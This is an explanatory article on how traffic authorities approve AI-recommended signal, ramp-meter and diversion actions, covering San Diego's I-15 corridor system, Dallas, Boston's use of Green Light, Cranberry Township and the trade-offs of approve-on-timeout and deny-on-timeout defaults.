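# Human approval of AI-recommended actions in urban traffic control, and when approval can be given in advance

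## What traffic control centres decide, and where AI recommendations enter

A traffic management centre is the control room from which a road authority monitors its roads and operates the signals, signs and lanes on them. Software now recommends many of the changes, such as a few more seconds of green at a junction, a lower speed limit upstream of a queue, or a diversion around a crash. The operator, who has authority over the devices, can approve, reject, change or cancel an action. Some authorities want the operator to approve every action. Others have agreed in advance that the software may carry out certain kinds of action by itself, while the operator decides on the rest.

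In urban traffic control, the term AI covers machine-learning models that infer a junction's behaviour from phone data, groups of software agents that write and issue signal plans, and, as some authorities use it, adaptive signals of a kind that dates from the 1970s. For approval, the technique usually matters less than how soon an action has to happen and how easily someone can undo it.

### The control room

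Operators handle requests for approval on top of other work, which takes up most of their shift. *Human Factors Guidelines for Transportation Management Centers* (2018), from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), covers this other work, which includes tracking incidents, answering alarms, writing messages for road signs, and keeping the public information line and website up to date. It has separate guidelines on multitasking, interruptions and vigilance.

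Traffic signals are the main control device on city streets, while motorways use a wider range. Ramp meters are signals on entry ramps that release vehicles a few at a time, so that a platoon from the nearest junction does not join a full motorway all at once. Variable speed limits slow drivers before they reach a queue. Message signs show warnings and suggested routes. Lane control signals show which lanes are open, which lets an authority run traffic on the hard shoulder at peak times. The authority can also open a high-occupancy vehicle (HOV) lane to all traffic after a crash. An asset is any device or service that a plan can use, such as a bus route.

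Operators share responsibility for these devices with engineers and specialists. Adjusting ramp meters or lane speeds, reversing a lane or opening a shoulder can require approval from a trained engineer, according to the National Academies' *Active Traffic Management Strategies* (2024), a planning guide for US road agencies. When Ohio introduced a part-time shoulder lane on the I-670 motorway in Columbus, its transportation department created a specialist post above the ordinary operator. The specialist decides when to open the shoulder, change the speeds and set the lane signals, and can do so from outside the control room. Human approval may therefore mean very different checks: a single click by a shift operator, a decision by a specialist working remotely, or a morning spent by an engineer studying the junction's drawings.

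### How signal timing works

A phase is a set of traffic movements that can have green together without conflict, such as both directions of the main road. The cycle length is the time a signal takes to run through all its phases once, and the green split is the share of the cycle each phase gets. The offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next.

On a road where traffic moves at 50 km/h, a car covers the 300 metres between two junctions in about 22 seconds. If the second signal turns green 22 seconds after the first, vehicles released at the first arrive on green. This works only if both signals have the same cycle length, or one's is a simple fraction of the other's. Otherwise the offset drifts from one cycle to the next. FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring* suggests that cycle length may be the most important of the three settings because it governs the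 timing of the whole group.

A timing plan is one combination of cycle length, splits and offsets. A city typically stores several, such as plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the weekend. Changing any one of the settings makes a new plan, as FHWA's *Coordination Timing Issues* explains, and the controller then has to go through a transition before it runs the new plan properly. Coordination suffers during the transition even if the new plan is good, so a system that switches too often can lose what it gains.

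The settings also differ in how far their effects spread. Moving five seconds from one phase to another mostly affects the people at that junction. Lengthening the cycle looks like a similarly small change to a number on screen, but it makes pedestrians wait longer and, in a coordinated group, also lengthens the cycle at neighbouring junctions.

### Three speeds of decision

Retiming a junction takes days or weeks. FHWA's *Developing Signal Timing Plans* documents the conventional process, in which engineers collect traffic data, model the traffic, choose a cycle length, install the plan in the field, and compare traffic before and after. Waiting for approval does not leave drivers in a growing queue, so an engineer has time to visit the site and ask a colleague. The engineer can also restore the old timings if the new ones perform poorly.

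Choosing a response plan takes minutes. A response plan is a set of coordinated device changes for one incident or period of congestion. After a motorway crash, for example, it might combine longer greens on the parallel street, slower metering on the ramps upstream and a diversion message. The software that assesses the traffic and recommends such plans is called a decision support system. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *TMC Traffic Management Decision Support Functional Area* gives a standard specification, in which the software identifies imbalances in the network, compares the impact of possible actions and recommends one to the operator. Iteris' *RM3P AI-Based Decision Support System* describes the same division of labour in Virginia's planned AI system, and earlier systems in San Diego and Dallas also worked this way. With only minutes to decide, the operator can look at the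 recommendation but has hardly any time to investigate it. Meanwhile the queue grows, and a plan that suited the traffic at 5.10 may not suit it at 5.25.

Continuous adjustment happens every few seconds or minutes. Adaptive signals adjust their green times from cycle to cycle, and variable speed limits change with detector readings. On a Tennessee motorway, a controller trained by machine learning adjusts the speed limits in this way.

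An approval step designed for one of these speeds does not work at another. If software adjusts nine junctions once per two-minute cycle, an operator who had to approve every adjustment would get a request about every 13 seconds, and nine junctions is a small system. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that an AI system in the city's Haidian district can generate about 200 signal timing schemes within 50 seconds, and that it lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. A reviewer who had to check every scheme would have about a quarter of a second for each, even if only a few ever reached the street. It would also be a mistake to let retiming run without review because continuous adjustment has to, since a careful check of retiming takes only a few days.

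One control room can handle both conventional signal retimings and much quicker real-time adjustments. Boston's Traffic Management Center carried out 81 retimings in a fiscal year and typically made more than 1,000 real-time adjustments a month, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. That is roughly 150 adjustments for every retiming.

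### Signals that adjust themselves

Software that changes signals without an operator's approval has existed for about fifty years. The best-known example is SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System. Engineers in New South Wales developed it in 1974, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*, though Transport for NSW's *Who We Are* puts the start at 1975. Melbourne tried it in 1978, and Victoria adopted it in 1980. Sydney was still installing it when Sims and Dobinson described its design in *The Sydney coordinated adaptive traffic (SCAT) system philosophy and benefits* (1980). SCATS now runs at more than 65,000 junctions in 218 cities.

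In SCATS, detectors in each lane count vehicles and measure how densely they are packed. At the end of every green period, a central computer receives these measurements and adjusts the cycle length, splits and offsets. It can also decide which junctions to coordinate at any time, since some work better alone when traffic is light. No one approves the individual changes. Once engineers have configured a site, it needs no further manual intervention, according to *Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS)*, a brochure from the system's owner, Transport for NSW. Operators can still intervene, for instance during an incident or to set up a corridor of green lights, and the system keeps an audit trail of plan changes and manual interventions.

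Victoria had more than 4,000 signals on SCATS in 2018. If each junction were adjusted once every two minutes, operators would have to approve about 2,000 changes a minute.

This long record shows that a road authority can run signals without approving each change, but not that every newer system should have the same freedom. SCATS adjusts a short list of timing settings at sites that engineers have set up one by one, so people made decisions about each junction in advance. The brochure's performance figures, such as an average 28% cut in travel time, come from the system's owner with no study named, and they give little information about what happens when an adjustment is wrong. The use of SCATS does show that authorities accepted long ago that software can change some signals by itself. They still have to work out which decisions need a person, and whether that person is more useful before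 the action, during it or years earlier at the design stage.

### Consent, objection and the levels between

Engineers in other fields met the same problem. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in place of the common division of systems into automated and not automated. In a version Sheridan later restated with two colleagues, the person does everything at level 1. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person is told afterwards. At level 10 the computer ignores the person altogether.

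Critics objected, correctly, that the scale does not help a designer choose a level, although Sheridan and Verplank never offered it for that purpose. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restates the scale and partly answers the objection. It splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and lets each part have its own level. This suits traffic control well, because software can do nearly all the measuring and analysis at a junction while a person still types in the new timings.

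For approval, the step from level 5 (management by consent) to level 6 (management by exception) matters most. Under management by consent, the software may act only after a person has explicitly agreed. Under management by exception, it may start by itself and a person can object, so the action goes ahead if nobody answers.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, most often because pilots wanted to keep control. Their preferences moved towards management by exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was not critical. The survey measured preferences, so it does not show which arrangement is safer, and its findings may not apply to traffic operators. Still, the conditions that moved pilots towards exception closely resemble those of continuous signal adjustment, where time is short and any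 single change matters little.

An approval gate is the point at which a recommended action waits until a person or a rule lets it proceed. For example, software may propose opening an HOV lane to all traffic after a crash, with the proposal staying on the screen until the operator accepts it. An auto-approval class is a defined category of actions that software may carry out without approval of each one. Speed-limit changes on the I-15 motorway in Las Vegas are an example. According to the National Academies guide, Nevada's transportation department and its regional partner agreed, while developing the system, that the software would adjust speed limits automatically. They left the opening of the HOV lane, the lane control signals and the wrong-way driver alerts to operators. Few messages on a motorway sign are more urgent than a wrong-way driver warning, so urgency alone evidently did not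 decide what went into the class.

### What cities have put on record

Boston has documented its approval step better than most cities. Since 2024 it has used Project Green Light, a Google programme that infers a junction's current signal sequence from anonymised phone movements and looks for changes that would reduce delay. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, describes the procedure in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. Engineers get a notification and open a dashboard with a proposal such as "Reduce phase 1 by 5 seconds and add 5 seconds to phase 3." Google's software is not connected to the signal control system, so city staff must make any changes themselves. According to the City of Boston's *Project Green Light* page, the Traffic Management Center reviews the recommendations, and engineers can implement one in as little as five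 minutes.

In that review, the engineers have to check the phases, which the software deduces from vehicle movements and sometimes gets wrong, especially at complicated junctions. Some of its proposals resulted from broken detectors or wrongly configured plans, which needed fixing. Others raise policy questions, such as whether to lengthen the cycle beside a busy train station, which might help drivers at the expense of the pedestrians who are the street's main users.

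Boston has implemented recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions, with an average 13% reduction in delay at the modified ones. It also reversed the changes at about a third of the locations because they brought no improvement or did harm. City engineers had reviewed those changes too. They could catch a misread phase or a bad trade-off, but apparently could not predict well which sound-looking changes would work, so the city relied on measurements taken a few weeks later. This works well for retiming, where a poor change adds some delay for a few weeks before it is reversed. It would work much less well for a forty-minute diversion, which would be over before such measurements were available.

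Vancouver began a Green Light pilot on 17 July 2026. According to the city's answers to questions, reported in Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026), the recommendations are advisory, the city decides whether to implement each one, and Google does not connect to the city's signal systems. Vancouver also will not give Google its existing timing plans, so its engineers will be comparing each proposal with information the software never had, which gives them a decent chance of spotting a bad one. In Manchester, engineers often ignored Green Light's recommendations, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, in many cases because they had set the signals to favour buses or to influence which routes commuters chose.

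Both cities documented the slowest kind of decision. Public accounts of faster systems tend to describe the technology and leave out how its decisions are approved. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, software agents have run the signals at 62 junctions since June 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). One agent diagnoses congestion, another writes a timing plan and a third issues it, and the system runs a round of checks automatically every 15 to 20 minutes. Police officers used to watch the bottlenecks at rush hour and adjust signals by hand when needed. The article mentions guidance from the city's traffic authorities but names no one who approves a plan before it takes effect. The Beijing News' commentary the next day, *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), argued that such a system needs a plan for manual takeover when equipment or networks fail, but did not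 report whether Chaoyang has one.

Shanghai's arrangement is harder to classify. People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026) describes AI that traced a recurring jam to a hospital car park, where drivers queued on the road for a space. The traffic authority then carried out measures at 20 nearby junctions, which suggests that the AI made a recommendation and people decided whether to act on it. The article also describes AI controlling signals within milliseconds, but does not explain where each arrangement applies across the programme's 1,200 or more junctions.

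In 2025, Dubai's roads authority announced a signal system that adapts to traffic in real time and can simulate an adjustment before making it. The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *RTA Launches Traffic Signal Control System Upgrade*, does not specify whether a person or the software judges the simulated result.

Nine traffic signals on Highway 68 in Monterey County, California, switched to adaptive control on 4 May 2026, after months of field testing. A public board had approved the system as a whole in March 2025, when it voted for a five-year pilot. Caltrans' *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the state transportation department's notice to drivers, does not specify who can override the signals from day to day.

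## The steps from a detected problem to a change on the street

*San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* (Dion and Skabardonis, 2015) is the fullest public account of how a traffic problem becomes a request for approval and then a change on the street. It documents the decision support system that the region's agencies brought into full operation in early 2014 on a motorway corridor north of San Diego. The system covered the I-15 motorway, its reversible toll lanes, the parallel city streets and the express buses. Caltrans ran the ramp meters and the motorway signs, while the cities of San Diego, Poway and Escondido ran their own signals. A single response plan could therefore need approval from several control rooms, none of which had authority over the others.

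Most of the steps below use one of their examples, an incident on the northbound side near Westview Parkway that was likely to block four lanes for three hours.

### Detecting and confirming the event

The system received new data every minute from road detectors, signals, ramp meters and police incident reports. Every 15 minutes it compared the traffic with what was normal for that hour and type of day, and created an event if the difference was large enough. It compared speeds with the speed limit where demand was below capacity, and with past data where demand exceeded capacity, because routine rush-hour congestion is not an incident. Events could also come from the highway patrol's dispatch system or from an operator who typed one in.

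Each event had a location, a number of blocked lanes, a start time, an expected duration and an impact rating. An operator had to confirm the event before the system planned anything. This was the first point at which a person could intervene, and a correction could have a large effect because every later step depended on these fields. The system rated the closure of one motorway lane as medium impact and the closure of two or more as high. On a weekday outside the peak, that rating could determine whether the system considered an aggressive response, such as a sign telling drivers to leave the motorway for a named street.

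If a lorry is logged as blocking two lanes, an operator who sees on camera that it is blocking only one can correct the entry in seconds. By the time of plan approval, the same mistake would have been built into signal timings and ramp rates that look reasonable on screen. Operators also had to confirm each event only once. If conditions changed later, the system could update the event and plan again without another confirmation.

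### Assets and candidate plans

The system then checked which assets it could use. It could not use a sign showing a child-abduction alert, a signal under maintenance, or a signal that a city's operators had withdrawn. A timer could also exclude an asset that had just been in the previous plan. Operators set how far from the incident the system could look, for example 5 miles for ramp meters and 2 miles for signals. If it found no usable asset, the process stopped. A city that did not want a junction to take diverted traffic could therefore remove it at this stage and never receive a request about it.

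The scale of the system's response depended on what the agencies called the response posture, which combined the event's impact with the level of demand. A minor incident in light traffic got a conservative response, such as a slightly higher ramp metering rate. The Westview Parkway incident blocked four lanes and counted as high impact, which meant a moderate response in light traffic and an aggressive one in any heavier traffic.

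To build a plan, the system searched to either side of the incident for parallel routes, discarded those with too many congested stretches or unavailable signals, and combined the rest with signal timings, ramp-meter rates and sign messages. The National Academies' *Documentation for Integrated Corridor Management Deployments* lists 156 alternate routes, 260 junctions on local streets, 18 interchanges with ramp meters and 20 message signs. These could be combined in billions of ways, but the system recommended at most 15 plans at a time, and it generated five for Westview Parkway.

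Engineers had prepared many of the parts beforehand, including the stored signal timing plans. But the combination may have been new to everyone, so the forecast of its performance mattered a lot.

### The 60-minute simulation

The system simulated the corridor for the next 60 minutes, vehicle by vehicle, once for each plan and once for doing nothing. The simulation requires drivers' destinations, which detectors cannot measure, so the agencies had worked out typical trip patterns for 11 kinds of day, including Mondays, rainy weekdays and Christmas. If live traffic matched the usual pattern for that kind of day, the system used it unchanged. Otherwise it used live data for the first 15 minutes and an adjusted version of the historical pattern for the other 45.

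Projecting the detector readings took about 2 minutes, estimating the trips took up to 10, and running the simulation took less than 3. The agencies wanted a new evaluation every 5 minutes, so the system reused each trip estimate until the next was ready 15 minutes later. An evaluation at 8.10 therefore relied on a trip estimate begun at 7.45. The simulation would include a crash at 7.55, but the trip estimate would predate it.

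### How the score works

The system scored each plan by its effect on person-delay, which is the total time that people, as opposed to vehicles, lose. For each stretch of road, the calculation was:

$$D_{\text{person}} = (O_{\text{SOV}}V_{\text{SOV}} + O_{\text{HOV}}V_{\text{HOV}} + O_{\text{truck}}V_{\text{truck}} + O_{\text{bus}}V_{\text{bus}}) \times D_{\text{vehicle}}$$

Here $V$ is the number of vehicles of each kind, $O$ is the average number of people in each, and $D_{\text{vehicle}}$ is the average delay per vehicle. SOV stands for cars with only a driver and HOV for cars with passengers. Suppose a stretch of road carries 1,000 cars with one person each, 200 cars with an average of 2.5 people, 50 trucks with one person each and 10 buses with 40 people each. For these 1,950 people, an average delay of 2 minutes adds up to 65 person-hours. The buses are less than 1% of the vehicles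 but account for about a fifth of the person-hours of delay.

The score is the percentage by which a plan reduces this delay compared with doing nothing:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{nothing}} - D_{\text{plan}}}{D_{\text{nothing}}}$$

Doing nothing always scores 0, and a negative score means that a plan would increase delay. For Westview Parkway, the system recommended Plan D, which scored 0.29, a 0.29% reduction in delay. Plan B would have increased delay by 5.20% and Plan E by 3.87%. If doing nothing had led to 1,000 person-hours of delay, Plan D would have saved about 3 person-hours, while Plan B would have added 52 and Plan E 39.

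The comparison was useful here mainly because it identified two harmful plans. The predicted gain from Plan D is almost certainly smaller than the error in any hour-long traffic forecast. "Recommended" meant only that a plan was the best on the list. The agencies also required a minimum score before a plan could go ahead, and up to June 2015 that minimum was never below 6%.

A score also depends on which roads the system counts. It included every stretch inside a box around the incident, which by default reached up to 2 miles downstream, 6 miles upstream and 3 miles to either side. Outside the box, it added stretches where a plan changed the level of service, a standard grading of traffic conditions. A stretch added for one plan was counted for all the others too, so the system ranked every plan on the same roads. The percentage scores are harder to compare between incidents, because a plan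 that saves 50 person-hours scores 10 if the roads counted have 500 person-hours of delay, but 1 if they have 5,000.

### Approval, commands and the next round

The system sent the recommended plan to every agency whose devices it would change. All of them had to approve, and if one declined, the system rejected the whole plan or put it on hold. If an agency didn't reply, the system's settings determined whether to treat that as approval or refusal. One plan that went ahead, for afternoon congestion at Rancho Bernardo Road, combined a warning to drivers with new rates at two ramp meters and coordinated timings at 15 signals in San Diego and Poway, so it needed approval from Caltrans and both cities.

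Requiring everyone's agreement makes sense for a diversion, since sending motorway traffic onto streets whose signals have not changed could just move the queue. It also gives each agency a veto. The Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* reports that operators seldom declined, and suggests that one might do so because of a burst water main, a local outage or children arriving at a school. A simulation built on detector data could easily miss any of these, so local knowledge is probably the most useful thing an operator can contribute when approval has to be quick.

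After approval, the system sent commands to the devices through each agency's own control software. Its design also let operators override individual parts of a plan, such as the ramp metering. Detectors then picked up the changed traffic, and at the next check the system either kept the plan or developed a new one. It could in principle switch plans every five minutes, but evaluating a plan and putting it into effect took about 20 minutes, and from October 2014 each plan had to run for at least 22 minutes.

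In the two weeks from 28 February to 13 March 2015, the system planned responses to 61 events and ran 315 evaluations, including those of doing nothing. Over roughly the first year of operation, most scores were between −5 and +5, and very few plans were implemented. Operators probably had many more events to confirm than plans to approve.

### Dallas: choosing from plans agreed beforehand

Agencies along the US-75 motorway in Dallas gave most of their approvals before an incident happened. They developed and approved more than 400 response plans, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management*. Researchers at Texas A&M grouped past incidents by severity, direction, time of day, weather and traffic demand, and a model from Southern Methodist University estimated where drivers would go in the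 most common types of incident. Engineers then adjusted the signal timings for the expected traffic.

On the day, a set of expert rules selected a plan. Two of the rules were:

| Strategy | Lanes affected | Speed on US-75 | Queue on US-75 | Speed on frontage road | Speed on Greenville Avenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incident: short diversion to the frontage road | 1 or more | Below 30 mph | 0.5 to 1 mile | Above 20 mph | Not considered |
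| Major incident: diversion to the frontage road and Greenville Avenue | 2 or more | Below 30 mph | 1 mile or more | Below 20 mph | Above 20 mph |

The frontage road runs alongside the motorway, and Greenville Avenue is a parallel city street. Suppose a crash blocks two lanes, traffic behind it is moving at 18 mph, and the queue is 1.4 miles long. If traffic has slowed to 15 mph on the frontage road but is still moving at 28 mph on Greenville Avenue, the rules select the diversion that uses both roads. If the queue is only 0.7 miles long and the frontage road is just as slow, neither rule applies. In such cases, the system recommended no coordinated plan, and the agencies only informed travellers about the incident. The National Academies point out that many crashes never met all the conditions.

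A plan also had to meet two forecast limits. Compared with doing nothing, the predicted change had to be below 0% for US-75 in the direction of the incident and below 2% for the whole network. The measure was probably delay or travel time. If so, a plan had to help the motorway but could make the network as a whole worse by less than 2%. Such a plan would have been rated harmful under San Diego's single score, so the two regions had made different choices about how much disruption to accept on city streets to help the motorway.

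Once the rules had selected a plan, a coordinator from the regional transit agency decided whether to use it. One person could make this decision because the agencies had already agreed on the plan's content. Each city then activated its own part of the signal plan and checked every 15 minutes whether the congestion was clearing.

The Dallas coordinator had an easier task than an operator in San Diego, who might be looking at a combination nobody had used before. The coordinator mainly had to check whether the current incident resembled the one the engineers had planned for. But a fixed library of plans cannot cover everything, and agencies have to keep it up to date. Dallas was still writing and revising plans after it had more than 400.

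### Retiming with Google's Green Light

A city can take much longer to review a signal retiming, as Boston does with recommendations from Google's Green Light. The Seattle Department of Transportation, which also uses the programme, considers the recommendations alongside its usual review methods.

Google Research's *Green Light* lists the programme as available in more than 100 cities, but actual use is much more limited. According to Google's *AI for sustainability*, the company had shared recommendations for about 540 junctions by the end of 2025, some 420 of them added that year. Boston has changed timings at more than 225 junctions, so it must make up a large part of the programme.

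An engineer effectively approves a Green Light change twice, first when deciding whether to try it and again a few weeks later when deciding whether to keep it. For the second decision, the dashboard provides a measurement and a clear recommendation to keep the change or roll it back, as Boston's former Chief of Streets describes in the Eno Center for Transportation article. According to the article, Green Light can coordinate neighbouring signals but does not analyse a whole corridor, so before trying a change, engineers should check whether it may send a longer queue to another junction with less room for it.

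Boston's difficulty in predicting which changes would work seems to be common. Google researchers studied signal plan changes at more than 9,900 junctions in 10 cities over more than 40 days, according to an abstract on the Google Research page. They focused on changes in cycle time and found that many increased delay.

When Google reports on a change, it is assessing its own suggestion, so a second opinion is valuable. Boston evaluated the changes with INRIX, a traffic data company. In the pilot's second phase, delay at the newly retimed junctions fell by an average of 13.5% and unnecessary stops by 20%, according to the City of Boston. At Beacham Street and Maffa Way, where engineers improved coordination with the neighbouring signals, delay fell by 24%. The city did not say in its announcement whether the averages include changes that it later reversed. If they exclude those changes, they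 overstate the effect of a typical approved recommendation.

### Recommendations by email in Cranberry Township

Cranberry Township in Pennsylvania has 18 traffic signals near the junction of two busy motorways. When one is blocked, many drivers divert onto the local roads, and operators often used to learn of this from complaints. The township had prepared six signal plans for such incidents. Plan A, for example, was for incidents on southbound I-79 north of Route 228. It favoured southbound traffic on the parallel US 19 and put the whole network on a 175-second cycle.

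*Learning to Recommend Signal Plans Under Incidents With Real-time Traffic Prediction* (Yao and Qian, 2020) describes a model that recommends one of these plans before the jam reaches the town. A neural network predicts speeds on each road up to 30 minutes ahead from recent speeds, incident reports, weather and the time of day. Its typical error at 30 minutes was 3.6 mph, compared with 6.1 mph for assuming that speeds would not change. The second part of the model compares the current and predicted traffic with the conditions for which engineers designed each plan. It scores every plan, along with the option of using no plan, and selects the highest. The model must leave at least 20 minutes between changes, to limit transitions.

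The researchers split the task because they had records of only four occasions on which operators had used an incident plan, each with a different plan. They tested the matching part on each occasion after training it on the other three. When the model recommended a plan, it agreed with what the operators had done 96.75% of the time, and its recommendations covered 87.5% of the time for which operators had kept a plan running. The second figure was lower because the model often ended a plan sooner than the operators had. On average, its recommendation came 22.5 minutes before the first report on Waze, a navigation app whose users report crashes and jams.

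The test covered only four incidents, and it measured agreement with the operators, who may not have made the best choice. The precision and recall scores cover only periods when an incident plan was running, so they do not measure how often the model would raise a false alarm on an ordinary day. An operator who gets several needless emails a week may stop reading them.

*Predictive Real-time Traffic Management in Large-Scale Networks Using Model-based AI*, a set of slides by Yao, Ke and colleagues, describes the township's use of the system, which monitored traffic around the clock and emailed its recommendations to the operators. In field trials, operators could start incident plans 15 to 50 minutes earlier than without it, and delay in one morning incident on I-79 fell by 60%. The earlier start is the more convincing result, since the 60% comes from a single incident.

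An early warning also means that operators may have to approve a response to a forecast instead of a confirmed event. In San Diego, operators confirmed an event that had usually already disturbed traffic. In Cranberry Township, an email could arrive when nobody had reported a crash and the local roads were still clear. The operator could look for a crash on the motorway cameras, but otherwise had to trust the forecast or wait and lose some of the advantage of acting early. Early action would also make the forecasts less reliable, because the researchers trained the model on days without incident plans and assumed that late action by operators made little difference to a severe jam. They wrote that the township will need a new prediction model once operators act early.

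### What an approval record must contain

The Cranberry Township model could be built only because operators had recorded when they used each plan. San Diego kept much more detailed records. Its log for an incident in Escondido on 25 March 2015 lists ten times between 8.34 and 10.32 a.m. when the system produced plans. It includes the detour, signals and ramp meter in the 8.38 plan, which scored 3.9. A plan at 9.00 scored 1.4. The agencies used none of the plans because the minimum score at the time was 7%. If the log had held only approved plans, it would have had no entry for that morning, and nobody could have checked later whether doing nothing was the right decision.

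None of these projects published a standard list of contents. To reconstruct an approval from start to finish, however, a reviewer would need the following:

- **The event.** Its source, location, blocked lanes and expected duration, who confirmed it, and every later edit with its time.
- **The data and settings.** The age of the detector readings and trip estimate, the detectors that the system treated as faulty, and the software version and thresholds in force. In November 2014, San Diego's team found that the data service often rejected correct readings downstream of an incident because traffic there was so light. The system had filled the gaps with historical data, which caused large swings in the scores. Without this entry, nobody can work out which past approvals such an error affected.
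- **The options.** Every plan that the system considered, including doing nothing, with its score and the roads that counted towards it. The entry should also list any assets that were unavailable, and why.
- **The commands.** For each device, the old setting, the new one, how long it lasts and what the device returns to afterwards. If the plan came from a library, its version matters as well as its number, since agencies revise their plans.
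- **The answers.** Who replied for each agency, when, and with what reason if they declined. If a rule supplied the answer, the entry should name the rule and the person who authorised it.
- **The result.** When each device actually changed, which ones failed to, how traffic compared with the forecast, and who ended the plan.

A record of a signal retiming has to stay open for some weeks, until the decision to keep or reverse the change is added. On the first day, it should include the engineer's reason for accepting the change, the old timings, and a date for the follow-up measurement.

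## What happens when an agency does not answer

An operator may miss a request for approval while handling another crash, on a long phone call with the police or at the end of a shift. In San Diego, where a plan needed the approval of every agency it affected, one missed request could stop the response for a whole corridor. The agencies had to decide in advance whether an unanswered request counted as approval or refusal.

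### The four settings

Dion and Skabardonis describe four settings, from which operators could choose a default for each type of asset, such as ramp meters or message signs:

| Setting | Does the system ask the operator? | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | No | The system cannot use the asset |
| Auto approve | No | The system can use the asset |
| Deny on timeout | Yes | The system cannot use the asset once the time is up |
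| Approve on timeout | Yes | The system can use the asset once the time is up |

Deny on timeout and approve on timeout work identically as long as somebody answers. They differ only when nobody does.

One plan could include assets with different settings. For example, a diversion plan might need two ramp meters set to "auto approve", twelve signals set to "approve on timeout" and one message sign set to "deny on timeout". If nobody answers, the system can use the meters and signals but not the sign, so the streets would be ready for diverted traffic but no sign would tell drivers to divert. If the plan needs approval for every part, the sign's denial stops the whole plan, even though the other fourteen assets are approved.

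The system had one timer after which silence counted as approval and another after which it counted as refusal. A very short approval timer amounts to automatic approval, since hardly anyone could object in time. A long timer gives operators a fair chance to review the recommendation, but the forecast gets older while they do. After a ten-minute wait, a sixth of the 60 minutes the system simulated has already passed.

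### A plan that needs five answers

The San Diego Association of Governments (SANDAG) led the project. SANDAG's *I-15 Integrated Corridor Management System Requirements* (2011) lists Caltrans, the three cities and two transit agencies among the project's partners. A large diversion could plausibly need approval from five of these partners.

Suppose that each of the five answers in time with a probability of 0.9, that none objects, and that one agency's silence has no bearing on whether the others answer. Under deny on timeout, the probability that the plan proceeds is:

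$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A plan that every agency would accept always proceeds under approve on timeout. With five agencies, deny on timeout blocks 41% of such plans. With three, as in the plan for Rancho Bernardo Road, it would block 27%. For 90% of such plans to proceed with five agencies, each agency would have to answer about 98% of its requests.

Now suppose a water main has just burst on the detour, which makes the plan a bad one, and only Poway's operator knows about it. Under deny on timeout, the plan is blocked whether the operator refuses it or misses the request. Under approve on timeout, it goes ahead whenever the operator misses the request, which is 10% of the time.

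The better default depends on how common such plans are and how much harm they do. Let $b$ be the share of plans that one agency alone has a reason to refuse, $G$ the benefit of a good plan and $H$ the harm from a bad one. Switching from deny on timeout to approve on timeout gains $0.41(1-b)G$ per plan and costs $0.10\,bH$. The two are equal when:

$$\frac{H}{G} = \frac{0.41\,(1-b)}{0.10\,b}$$

If 5% of plans are bad, deny on timeout is the better choice only when a bad plan does at least about 78 times as much harm as a good plan does good. Approve on timeout is therefore clearly better when the worst outcome is a longer queue. The choice is much harder when a child could be injured. The Federal Highway Administration notes that San Diego's agencies had safety concerns about sending traffic past schools at the start and end of the school day, and it is not obvious that any reduction in delay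 would make up for such an injury.

### When several agencies are silent at once

The calculation assumes that agencies miss requests independently, which is unlikely at night. If all five control rooms were empty for the same tenth of the time and answered every request otherwise, each would still answer 90% of its requests, but under deny on timeout a good plan would proceed 90% of the time instead of 59%. If the absences never overlapped, the figure would be 50%. The agencies' average response rates are therefore not enough to predict how often a good plan will proceed.

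When agencies are absent at the same time, approve on timeout rescues only 10% of good plans instead of 41%, and the break-even ratio falls from 78 to 19. The bad plans that get through also fall in the hours when nobody is watching the road. Having several agencies review a plan gives less protection too. Two agencies that know about the burst main are both silent 1% of the time if they miss requests independently, but 10% of the time if they are always absent together.

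An agency can fail to answer for the same reason it would have refused the plan. An operator who knows about a burst main, for example, is probably busy dealing with it. If the chance of an answer falls to 0.5 in such cases, approve on timeout lets through half of the bad plans instead of a tenth. Combined with shared absences, this lowers the break-even ratio to about 4, so deny on timeout would be the better rule if a bad plan did five times as much harm as a good plan did good.

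In a regional emergency, such as a wildfire or a widespread power cut, operators in every control room could be busy while detours close and requests pile up. An agency that wants to know whether it is safe to approve requests on timeout should measure how often its operators answer at night and during major incidents, because a yearly average would mostly reflect ordinary daytime conditions.

### San Diego's switch in March 2014

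San Diego's agencies began with deny on timeout so that operators would review every recommendation. They switched to approve on timeout in March 2014, when the system officially went into operation. According to the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) fact sheet *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Sites*, the agencies had become comfortable enough with the system to let plans go ahead after the timeout.

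That comfort must have come mostly from trials and tests, because official operation had given the agencies little experience with the system. At first, the system would put a plan into effect only if it was predicted to reduce delay by 25%, and hardly any plan met that threshold. In the week of 3 to 9 April, after the switch, the system recorded 35 events and planned a response to none of them. USDOT's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021), a later case study, reports that trust in the software took time to develop, and that the system was not in daily use and had few activations during the evaluation period.

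The high threshold probably made the switch feel safe. In March, an agency's silence counted as approval only for plans with exceptionally good forecasts. By 21 May, the agencies had cut the threshold to 8%. The setting kept the same name but now covered many more plans, including ones with much smaller predicted benefits.

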